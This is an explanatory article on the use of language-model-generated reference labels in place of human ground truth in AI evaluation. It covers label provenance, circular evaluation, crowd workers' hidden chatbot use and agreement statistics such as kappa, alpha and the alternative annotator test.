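# Model-generated labels in place of human ground truth in AI evaluation

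## What reference labels are for, and why models now write them

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how well the system does a task. It compares the system's answer for each item, such as a question, picture or comment, with a reference label, which is the answer that counts as correct. Researchers also call reference labels ground truth or gold labels. People used to write nearly all of them, but large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now write many. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes researchers using these models to label new datasets, refine existing ones and grade other systems.

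Suppose a website wants to know whether a program can pick out abusive comments. Five comments are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Comment | Reference label | Tested system's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great write-up, thanks." | not abusive | not abusive | yes |
| "You people are vermin." | abusive | abusive | yes |
| "Nobody asked you, clown." | abusive | not abusive | no |
| "This recipe is a crime." | not abusive | not abusive | yes |
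| "Crawl back under your rock." | abusive | abusive | yes |

The system matches four labels out of five and scores 80%. If someone reconsiders the third comment and changes its reference label to "not abusive", the score rises to 100%, although the system has not changed. Soboroff (2024) wrote in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that such evaluations measure "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". The percentage would stay the same if the two middle columns swapped places, and one column counts as the truth only because the people running the evaluation decided that it does.

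### How people write reference labels

The work usually starts with guidelines, also called a codebook, which define each label, give rules for borderline cases and include some examples. Annotators then use the guidelines to label the items. They may be crowd workers, who take short paid tasks through an online platform, or trained assistants, or specialists. Several annotators often label each item separately, since one person can get tired, misread a rule or have an odd view of a case. The organisers then reduce their answers to one by majority vote or by adjudication, in which further review, usually by experts, settles the disputed items.

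For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed the whole procedure to produce reference labels describing 72 annotation tasks in 41 research papers. Their 12 annotators ran pilot rounds and debated the categories until they had workable definitions. At least two people then labelled each paper independently, and their answers matched 79.2% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, and a third annotator decided any that remained. The staff time for this small set cost about €6,300.

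Voting is cheaper and can do surprisingly well. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. A majority vote among 48 of them matched the reference label on 86.2% of items, while a selected group of the more accurate participants averaged 78.5%. Voting can correct scattered mistakes but not those that most voters make, and here many people had trouble with "everyone" and "no one", which the instructions classed as plural. Their written comments persuaded Hartmann that the instructions were at fault, and Hartmann revised the categories for later work.

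People who download a finished dataset often cannot find out any of this. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to read 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that the papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of annotation tasks, but reported on guidelines for only 34.1% and on training for 18.7%. The missing information is part of a label's provenance, the record of who or what produced the label, when, and what the labeler had seen.

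### What a human label is evidence of

Suppose a chatbot answers a patient's question about a medicine. An annotator can label whether the maximum dose it gives is correct, whether it should have sent the patient to a doctor, and whether the answer came across as dismissive, but these three labels are evidence of quite different things.

The dose is a fact that can be checked against the package leaflet, and if the label disagrees with the leaflet, the label is wrong. Such a label reports something outside the annotator, so its value depends on how well the annotator could see it and how much care they took. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, gave running a piece of code and checking a mathematical answer as examples of tasks with an outside standard. They also used a set of small photographs that had both original labels and many later human ones, and the average annotator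 matched the originals 94% of the time. Where a check exists, it matters less who proposed the label, because anyone can run the check.

Whether to send the patient to a doctor is a matter of expert judgement that no leaflet settles. The label is evidence of what a competent person concludes when applying the guidelines to this case, and it is stronger evidence when other competent people independently reach the same conclusion. The label also depends on the guidelines. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students labelled texts from 14 political science studies. On one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was roughly 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they relabelled the same texts with a clearer codebook, it rose to 0.64. So when a model's label differs from an expert's,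 either may be wrong, or the text and the guidelines may allow both answers.

Some questions ask about people's own reactions, preferences or values, such as whether the answer felt dismissive. Apart from a careless click, the annotator can hardly be mistaken, because the label is a sample of what the evaluation is meant to measure. It is direct evidence about one person and indirect evidence about the group that person comes from, so the result depends partly on the choice of annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which annotators' demographic background affected their ratings of offensiveness and their political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. Majority voting suits such questions poorly because it discards minority reactions. If 40% of readers find a comment offensive, the recorded label is still "not offensive".

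A model's label for a reaction is a prediction of how people would respond, and only people's responses can confirm it. The prediction can also seem accurate while missing some people's views. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, annotators fell into a larger and a smaller group with different views, and a model that followed only the larger group usually passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator. For studies focused on how people differ, they recommend variants of the test, including one that checks each group separately.

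Many real labels fit more than one of these categories. "Abusive" in the table above is an expert judgement if a moderator applies a written policy, and a reaction if readers say whether the comment would upset them, but the column heading would be the same in both datasets.

### Labelling models and judges

A model can be used at two points in an evaluation. A labelling model writes reference labels, which stay in the dataset for reuse. A judge grades the tested system's outputs while the evaluation is running. For the abusive comments, a labelling model would fill in the second column once, before any system was tested. A judge would read each comment with the system's answer and decide whether to give credit.

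The literature does not consistently use separate terms for labelling data and grading outputs. Calderon and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" for any labelling or grading that people used to do, while noting that the phrase more often means one model assessing another's output. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, separate grading outputs from constructing data. The distinction matters in practice because people can inspect, dispute and correct a stored label, but they can also copy it into a new file under the heading "gold" and lose track of where it came from. A judge model generates a new verdict on every run, and that verdict may change when the provider updates the model.

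A model's output can determine what counts as correct, whether the model writes the labels or judges the answers. When a model writes the labels, the tested system gains a point by giving the same answer as that model. When a judge has no human-written answer to compare against, its approval is the only standard. If the judge only checks whether the system's answer means the same as an expert's, the expert's answer still largely determines what counts as correct, though the judge can misread either text.

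### Why the work moved to models

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed the reasons researchers give for using model judges and found four recurring assumptions: that models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Researchers give the same reasons for having models write stored labels.

Model labels can be far cheaper than human ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compared the two on hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost $0.083 and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $0.001. Specialists cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. But the saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts crowd work at £0.41 per example, a self-hosted model at about $0.0025, and the top-priced GPT-5.2 Pro at about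 $0.36. The crowd price covered three separate opinions on each example, so each human opinion cost less than one from GPT-5.2 Pro.

Human labeling is also slow. At the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, six contractors typically take two to four weeks to judge which documents are relevant for one search task, according to Soboroff. They also need training and supervision. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, and its operator can rerun it on the whole dataset when the guidelines change. Old human labels also contain errors, which gives maintainers a reason to relabel even a fully labeled dataset.

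Model-written labels became respectable after early results in which models did better than crowd workers. The best known came from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), which appeared four months after ChatGPT's release. The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks were to label a text's relevance, topic, stance and framing of the issue. Three trained political science students supplied the reference labels. Gpt-3.5-turbo and US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, screened for good records, did the same tasks from the same codebook. The model received no labelled training examples for the task.

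On average, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, and its labels cost under $0.003 each, roughly a thirtieth of what the crowd workers' labels cost. But its accuracy in deciding whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts. Two runs of the model gave the same label 91% of the time at the default randomness setting and 97% of the time at a lower one. Pairs of trained students agreed 79% of the time, and pairs of crowd workers 56%.

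"Accuracy" in this study meant matching the students' labels, and only on texts where two students had agreed. The students' labels were therefore still the reference, so the study could not have shown that the model was better than the students. Leaving out the texts they disagreed on also removed cases where the right label was most in doubt. The figures of 91% and 97% are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that gives the same label twice may be repeating a mistake, whereas two students who agree have at least read the text separately.

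Other early comparisons had similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one classification task and matched them on two more. Later results are mixed. Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets and found statistical support for replacing a human annotator in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. That number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

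### Three risks

Replacing human labels with model labels exposes a score to circular evaluation, to inherited model bias, and to the loss of an independent reference.

An evaluation is circular when its reference labels depend on the tested system, one of its components or a related model. In the extreme case, a model takes a test whose answers it wrote, and scores 100% if it is consistent. Partial cases are easier to miss. Soboroff points out that search systems now contain the same language models that researchers would like to use to judge search results. When a system improves on the labelling model, it loses points because its better answers don't match the stored labels.

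Bias can carry over even when the labelling model and the tested system come from different companies, because models trained in similar ways may make errors on the same items. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had models check the labels of English and Quebec French grammar tests, in which each item pairs an acceptable sentence with a faulty one. Among items whose labels native speakers supported, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main checking model had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting every item it flagged raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of items at random did not change it.

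The remaining danger is that model labels replace the human-written reference labels in an existing, or legacy, dataset and nobody keeps the originals. Having people approve the model's suggestions does not fully make up for that loss. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) objects that the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion. The influence of that answer on the reviewer is called anchoring. Blind labelling avoids it by using people who have seen no model's answer to the item. A held-out human set consists of blind human labels kept apart from training, prompt tuning and relabelling. Without one, a maintainer has no independent way to tell how far shared errors or circularity have moved a score that depends on human judgement.

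## Finding out who wrote the labels

A dataset's name and abstract rarely show whether people or a model wrote the labels used to compute a score. The source of the labels can differ between two columns of one file, or between the test sets for two models in one paper. The following audit works on any dataset, but how much it reveals depends on what the maintainers kept.

1. Write down the exact files: the version, the download date, the split (the training part or the test part, for example) and the label column that the score uses.
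2. Look for a column that names the source of each label. Count its values separately for each split and each label column.
3. Read the paper's annotation section and appendices, and trace each kind of label from its first author to its last editor. Check that the number of annotations fits the number of items.
4. Compare the files with the previous release. Look for changed labels, added rows and items that appear in two splits.
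5. If people wrote the labels, find out where the organisers recruited them, when they worked, what they saw on the screen and whether anyone checked for model use. Ask for each annotator's separate answers.
6. Enter "unknown" for whatever is still missing, and compute the score separately for each group of labels that shares an author.

### Relabelled files and later versions

Model labels enter a dataset most directly through relabelling, when someone runs a model over an old dataset and stores its answers. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) compares model labels with a dataset's "golden" ones. In one setup, training on GPT-4's labels improved results over the baseline by 33.1%, compared with 16.1% for the golden labels. The paper attributes the larger gain to the model's labels being more consistent. But the comparison is circular if GPT-4 also labelled the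 test items, so a reader has to check which labels were used to score the test before accepting that explanation. Some labels come from both a model and people. In *ELTEX* (2025), people edited GPT-4o's preliminary labels, and the edited labels were then used as ground truth to measure GPT-4o's accuracy.

Model-generated labels are harder to spot when they enter a dataset in a new version that keeps the old name. The first release of Nvidia's Aegis, a collection of conversations for training and testing safety filters, had 26,541 examples. According to *AEGIS* (2024), each example received at least three annotations of the whole conversation. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) wanted separate labels for the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, but their annotators still labelled whole conversations. If a user asked for something harmful and the chatbot refused, the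 conversation was unsafe but the response was fine. They therefore used the human vote as the prompt label, and also as the response label if people had voted "safe". If people had voted "unsafe", three language models voted on the response.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained a filter on labels from this jury of models instead of the conversation-level labels, the filter's F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose from 0.511 to 0.753 on one test of responses and from 0.521 to 0.789 on another. But their overview of the dataset mentions human-annotated safety labels on all splits, and a hurried reader would assume that humans labelled the responses too.

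The choice of jury matters too. Ghosh and colleagues picked the combination of models whose labels correlated best with those of WildGuard, an existing safety filter whose licence kept them from using it directly. They later tested WildGuard on Aegis 2.0. It beat the next best outside filter by 0.819 to 0.773 on prompts, which humans labelled, and by 0.835 to 0.674 on responses, which the jury labelled. WildGuard may be better at judging responses, but a jury chosen to resemble it would produce the same pattern.

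The files of NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0* show where its labels came from more clearly than the overview does. One column gives the source of each prompt label, which is always "human", and another gives the source of each response label, which can be one of three values, including "llm_jury". Ghosh and colleagues report at least three annotations per instance and 86,736 in total, but three for each of the 34,248 samples would make 102,744. The 2024 paper gives the same total for its smaller collection, so the annotation figures probably describe the older data.

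Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, checked the released files before training on them. They found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows shared a prompt with the training data, and that 34 of those had different labels in the two sets. A file of 5,000 added refusals also repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts already in the training data. An auditor could start with the 34 prompts whose labels conflict, though these checks don't show which label is correct.

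### A few human labels and a model for the rest

Sometimes experts label a small part of a dataset, and a model tuned to imitate them labels the rest. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, did this to test a judge of code quality. Senior engineers provided the reference scores for 15 of the 54 code directories, rating each on four qualities and overall, and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, on a five-point scale, and used it to generate the reference scores for the other 39.

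Wahi discloses this plainly, says that the alternative was no benchmark at all, and declines to call the whole set expert human labels. But a later section refers to "54 expert-labeled repositories", and another describes a gain in agreement "with human experts" across all 54. Someone who went straight to the results would wrongly conclude that human experts had labeled all 54 repositories.

The mixture also makes one result hard to interpret. With one prompt, the judge gave exactly the reference score on 80% of a 15-directory subset, but on only 51.9% of the full set. If the subset is the one the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of their 15 scores and 28 of all 54, which leaves 16 of the 39 (41%) that the model labelled. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, since the tuning had used the 15 directories. That may be right, but the labelling model could also have drifted from the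 engineers' standards on the other 39. Only engineers' scores for some of those directories would show whether it had.

Labels that come from people also need checking. Wahi's other labels came from contract reviewers, and a program converted their feedback into "violative" or "non-violative". It entered "non-violative" whenever it didn't find a particular string in the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. An automatic optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the tested system's instructions because following them had lowered the system's score. Comparing a handful of reviewers' comments with the stored labels would have exposed the fault.

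### Human test labels for one model, GPT-4o mini's for the next

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model's internal activity, before it finishes reasoning step by step, shows if it will solve a maths problem. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of problems, and trained small classifiers to predict each answer's reference label, "correct" or "incorrect". Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

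Master's students in technical subjects, paid €16 an hour, labelled the test answers for Llama, while GPT-4o mini labelled those for Mistral. The results for one problem set, AQuA, show why the difference matters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the training labels | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Author of the test labels | students | GPT-4o mini |
| Classifier that reads only the text, whole answer | 50.6% | 71.8% |
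| Classifier that reads internal activity, whole answer | 69.4% | 80.2% |

Both classifiers look much better on Mistral's test set than on Llama's. If GPT-4o mini has grading habits, such as accepting a certain kind of wrong answer, a classifier can learn them from the training labels. Repeating those habits raises the classifier's score on Mistral's test set and lowers it on Llama's.

Data from Afzal and colleagues put a rough limit on this effect. The students and GPT-4o mini agreed on 90.9% of Llama's AQuA answers, and changing 9.1% of the test labels can move a fixed classifier's accuracy by at most 9.1 points. If GPT-4o mini was about as reliable on Mistral's answers, the change of marker can't explain all of the 21-point gap between the text-only classifiers, but it could explain most of the 11-point gap in the last row. Agreement was higher on the other two problem sets, at 94.8% and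 93.4%, so the maximum effect is smaller there.

Afzal and colleagues disclose the source of their labels well. They state which annotator labelled each half of their results table, advise caution with the Mistral figures, and use only Llama in some of their analyses.

### How papers describe their annotators

Many datasets have no source column, which leaves the paper as the main evidence. The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues gives an idea of how much papers report. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "manual annotation" and found 1,995 candidates. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of six models they compared, read each paper in full and filled in 26 fields for each of the 2,667 human annotation tasks it found. On the 72 tasks that people had labelled and adjudicated, the model matched the final answer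 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other. It cost roughly €3 a task, against €88 for the human set.

The audit's own labels were also written by a model, but the model is known and the labels had a human check. The audit advises against using them to judge individual papers.

Papers reported recruitment well but guidelines and training poorly, and they were uneven on other details too. They gave the number of items for 86.0% of tasks, but the annotators' command of the language for only 24.0%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reported. The average score rose from 2018 to 2021, then levelled off after the conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022. The researchers saw no sign of a large immediate improvement from the checklist. Throughout the period, papers that used people to evaluate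 models gave fewer details than papers that built datasets, so the human judgements behind a comparison of systems tend to be harder to trace.

Researchers may have taken a step without reporting it. But searching abstracts for annotation terms favours papers by researchers who take annotation seriously, so the rates for the whole field may well be lower.

### Crowd workers who use a model

Even a careful description of who wrote the labels can be wrong, because crowd workers may paste the task into a chatbot without telling the researchers. The first estimates date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) used a model to help summarise abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023)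 estimated about 30% for another summarisation task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

Newer figures depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts.

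Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce model use, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model. Also, 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Researchers who run such studies know about the problem. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 of them between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had noticed model use. The survey doesn't show how many workers used models, and researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to reply. Nearly all of the 44 had expected model use, and about three quarters of those who expected it had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks.

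The signs they relied on most were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor guide, since Xu and Malkin's suspected model users took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds against 372), though the difference was not statistically significant. How the 44 handled the suspect answers matters more for provenance. Twenty-five excluded them and twelve kept them with a flag, but six kept some without any special treatment, so anyone who reuses data from those six projects could mistake a model's answers for human ones.

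All these figures concern written answers. A worker who labels comments by clicking a button leaves no writing style to recognise and no pasted text. Comparing the labels with experts' may not help either, because labels that match experts' well could come from careful people or from a model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowd workers labelled political texts with copying and pasting disabled, and they agreed with the human coders less than models did. The models' agreement with the coders rose and fell with the coders' agreement among themselves.

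### Testing crowd labels without an answer key

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for labels that crowd workers may have copied from a chatbot. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how their answers relate to other workers' answers. Simple agreement would be a bad measure, because two workers who copy the same chatbot agree nearly all the time. The test instead measures agreement that the chatbot's answer doesn't explain.

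1. The organiser has a language model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. The organiser groups the items by the model's label. All comparisons take place within a group, such as the comments that the model labels "abusive".
3. Within each group, the organiser works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. For answers *h* and *l* and model label *k*, this is the sign of P(*h*, *l* | *k*) − P(*h* | *k*) × P(*l* | *k*), the difference between how often two workers give that pair on the same item and how often they would by chance. A positive difference counts as agreement. With two possible labels, this usually just means giving the same one.
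4. For each of a worker's answers, the organiser picks a random second worker who labelled the same item, and adds a point if the two agree.
5. The organiser then compares the first worker's answer with the second worker's answer to a different item in the group, and subtracts a point if those agree.
6. The worker's score is the average of these results, weighted by how common each model label is.

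Suppose the model labels 100 comments "abusive", but careful readers would call only 60 of them abusive. Suppose also that two careful readers always give the same answer on the same comment. On two different comments, they match about 52% of the time by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). Each reader's score is the difference between these two rates, 0.48. A worker who copies the model answers "abusive" every time, which matches a careful reader 60% of the time whether they are looking at the same comment or different ones, so the worker scores zero.

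Real datasets don't record who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues added artificial cheats to existing ones. They replaced some labellers' answers with GPT-4's, and others' with answers that were random or nearly always the most common label. They then measured how often a randomly chosen genuine labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where guessing would give 0.5. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the result was 0.85, against 0.70 for the same method without the model's labels. On 3,459 social media comments, rated separately for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, the model's labels added only 0.01 or 0.02, because the method already did well without them.

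The test weakens when the cheats and the organiser use different models, because the organiser's labels then explain less of what the cheats' answers have in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with each likely model and keeping each worker's lowest score. The test is also unreliable against people who form their own view and then blend it with a chatbot's answer. The guarantee for that case requires the organiser's labels to account for nearly all the correlation among the cheats' answers. In the experiments they didn't, even when the cheats and the organiser used the same model.

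A harder problem arises when models outperform people, because whatever human workers' answers share beyond the model's answer may be a common mistake, which the test would reward. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to questions on which human judgement is the standard. Their five models, including GPT-4, are well behind current ones, so the results need repeating on newer models.

A low score doesn't justify rejecting one person's work. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder items or had used a model themselves. The test also requires separate answers from several workers per item, so nobody can run it if the maintainers kept only the majority label.

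### A provenance record

Most of this investigation would be unnecessary if maintainers recorded from the start who or what wrote the labels. The template in Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* has separate lines for the number of "algorithmic labels" and "human labels". This is a useful minimum, but totals don't show which labels came from which source. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for machine annotation to be published with the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings and the validation method. The record below applies these ideas to each label in a fictional dataset, ForumAbuse 2.0.

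| Comment | Label | Author | Model version and prompt | Date | What the author had seen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody asked you, clown." | abusive | crowd workers w03, w11 and w27, by two votes to one | none | 14 May 2019 | comment, guidelines 1 | original |
| "Nobody asked you, clown." | not abusive | labelling model | ExampleLM 4.1, build of 2 March 2026; prompt P7 | 11 April 2026 | comment, guidelines 2 | replaced |
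| "Nobody asked you, clown." | abusive | moderator m02 | none | 20 April 2026 | comment, guidelines 2, both earlier labels | current |
| "This recipe is a crime." | abusive | crowd workers w03, w08 and w19, by two votes to one | none | 14 May 2019 | comment, guidelines 1 | original |
| "This recipe is a crime." | not abusive | moderator m05 | none | 22 April 2026 | comment, guidelines 2 | current |
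| "Crawl back under your rock." | abusive | crowd workers w11, w19 and w27, unanimous | none | 15 May 2019 | comment, guidelines 1 | original |
| "Crawl back under your rock." | abusive | labelling model | ExampleLM 4.1, build of 2 March 2026; prompt P7 | 11 April 2026 | comment, guidelines 2 | current |
| "Nice one, Einstein." | not abusive | unknown | unknown | between 2021 and 2023 | unknown | current |

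Each label has its own row, and nobody overwrites a label. A correction adds a row and changes the status of the label it replaces, so the 2019 originals stay in place. "P7" points to a stored file with the full prompt and sampling settings. Another file contains the crowd workers' individual votes, in case someone wants to run a peer-prediction test.

Moderator m02 saw the model's answer before deciding, so that label isn't blind. Moderator m05's label could go into a held-out human set because m05 saw only the comment and the guidelines. Of the four current labels, two come from people (one of them blind), one comes from a model, and one has no known author. Anyone who publishes a score on ForumAbuse 2.0 can print those counts beside it.

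## Measuring how far a model agrees with people

A provenance record can show that a model wrote a label, but not whether people would have given the same one. To find that out, a maintainer needs a sample of items that the model and several people have labelled independently, and a way of comparing their answers.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Suppose people and a labelling model both sort 1,000 chatbot responses into harmful and harmless. People call 50 of them harmful. The model flags 20 of those 50, and 10 others.

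| | Model: harmful | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| People: harmless | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 960 items, so raw agreement is 96%. That sounds excellent, but a model that called every response harmless would reach 95%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how often the two would agree if each kept their own rate of "harmful" labels but handed them out at random:

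kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. People label 5% of items "harmful" and the model labels 3%. By chance, both labels would be "harmful" on 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of items and "harmless" on 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15%, so *C* is their sum, 0.923. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the model that never flags anything gets 0.

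Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. Nakamura and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. In the example, 80 of the 2,000 labels are "harmful", or 4%. Two labels drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of the time, and the actual pairs differ 4% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.48. Alpha is the more flexible of the two because it works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with ordered scales such as 1 to 5.

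Some researchers prefer a third coefficient, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can fall very low when one label dominates. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, the estimate is 7.7%, which gives an AC1 of 0.96, twice the kappa. Yet the model misses 30 of the 50 harmful responses, or 60%, and no single coefficient shows that. A maintainer who cares about harm has to report the share of harmful responses found alongside whichever coefficient they choose.

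Fixed thresholds don't help much either. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues note in *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8. They describe classroom videos on which coders often had over 90% raw agreement but a low kappa, because the coders marked the same events at slightly different times. High agreement can also mislead. If every annotator takes "student engagement" to mean raising a hand, they will agree almost perfectly but miss the quiet students who are paying attention.

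### How well people agree with each other

A model's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other on the same items, under the same guidelines. If two careful people reach a kappa of only 0.5 with each other, a model that reaches 0.48 with them is doing roughly as well as another person would. If they reach 0.8, then 0.48 is poor, and the model is missing something that people can see.

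*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) found that how closely models agreed with people depended on the task. For rating whether a variable's name fits its value, the mean alpha was 0.52 between pairs of people and 0.49 between a person and a model. For deciding whether a code change had resolved an automatic warning, it was 0.80 between people but only 0.15 between people and models.

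Agreement between people can also be so low that a model matches it too easily. Nakamura and colleagues split their 14 political science tasks into two halves by how well their three doctoral students agreed. In the better half, the students averaged an alpha of 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other half, the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, which looks good only because the students averaged 0.28. On one task, spotting emotive rhetoric, the students agreed no more than they would have by chance. The students worked without training or discussion by design, and the researchers think a trained team would have agreed more.

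Both figures also need to come from the same kind of comparison. Researchers often compare how well a model matches the majority vote with how well individual people match each other. On a yes-or-no task where everyone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, two people agree on 68% of items, but an equally accurate fourth person matches the majority vote of three others on 74%. A model that scores 74% may therefore seem better than people when it is exactly as good. It is fairer to compare the model with each person separately and average the results.

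Sometimes a model does better than people even on the fair comparison. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web pages, six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and education level. Each person had a higher average kappa with two strong models than with the other people, and *Essential-Web v1.0* cites this to justify using models as reference annotators. The result suggests that the models made fewer one-off mistakes than a typical person, but it doesn't measure mistakes that the models shared with all six people.

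### Equal kappa, opposite errors

Suppose a second labelling model flags 45 of the 50 harmful responses, and 79 harmless ones. Its raw agreement with people is 91.6%, and its kappa is the same as the first model's, 0.48. The two models make different errors, however. The first misses most of the harmful responses, while the second finds nearly all of them but also flags many harmless ones. If the labels were used to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful responses, the rate would be 5% with the human labels, 3% with the first model's and 12.4% with the second's.

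Real models with similar summary scores can also differ this much. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (Mohammed, Adams et al., 2026) tested how well four models could choose videos for a research dataset from the videos' titles and descriptions. GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 had similar F1 scores (0.37 and 0.40), but GPT-5.2 found 53% of the videos that most of the human annotators wanted to keep, while Gemma 4 found 86%.

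When there are more than two labels, a model can also confuse some labels more often than others. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had three models label sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people's behaviour or character, or assessing things. A senior researcher's labels were the reference. The models found 84–90% of the emotion sentences but only 16–22% of the sentences that judged people, often labelling these as emotion instead. A study of moral language that used the models' labels would miss about four in five of the relevant sentences. A table of counts like the one above, with a row and a column for each label, would show this confusion.

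### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two coefficients by eye doesn't show how small a gap is small enough, or whether the gap is due to chance. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators.

1. At least three people label a random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items is usually enough. The model labels them too.
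2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, they work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
3. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. The researcher turns the points into two rates, and runs a t-test of whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance called epsilon. If it is, the model beats that person.
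5. They repeat this with each person left out in turn. Because running several tests makes lucky wins more likely, they apply a correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, that keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%.
6. The share of people whom the model beats is its winning rate. If this is 0.5 or more, the model passes.

Suppose there are 100 items, and the model ties with the left-out person on 80. The person is closer to the others on 12 items, and the model is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so the person's rate is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. With an epsilon of 0.1, the gap of 0.04 is within the allowance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real gap of 0.1 (the p-value is about 0.09), so the model does not beat this person. With an epsilon of 0.2, the model beats this person easily.

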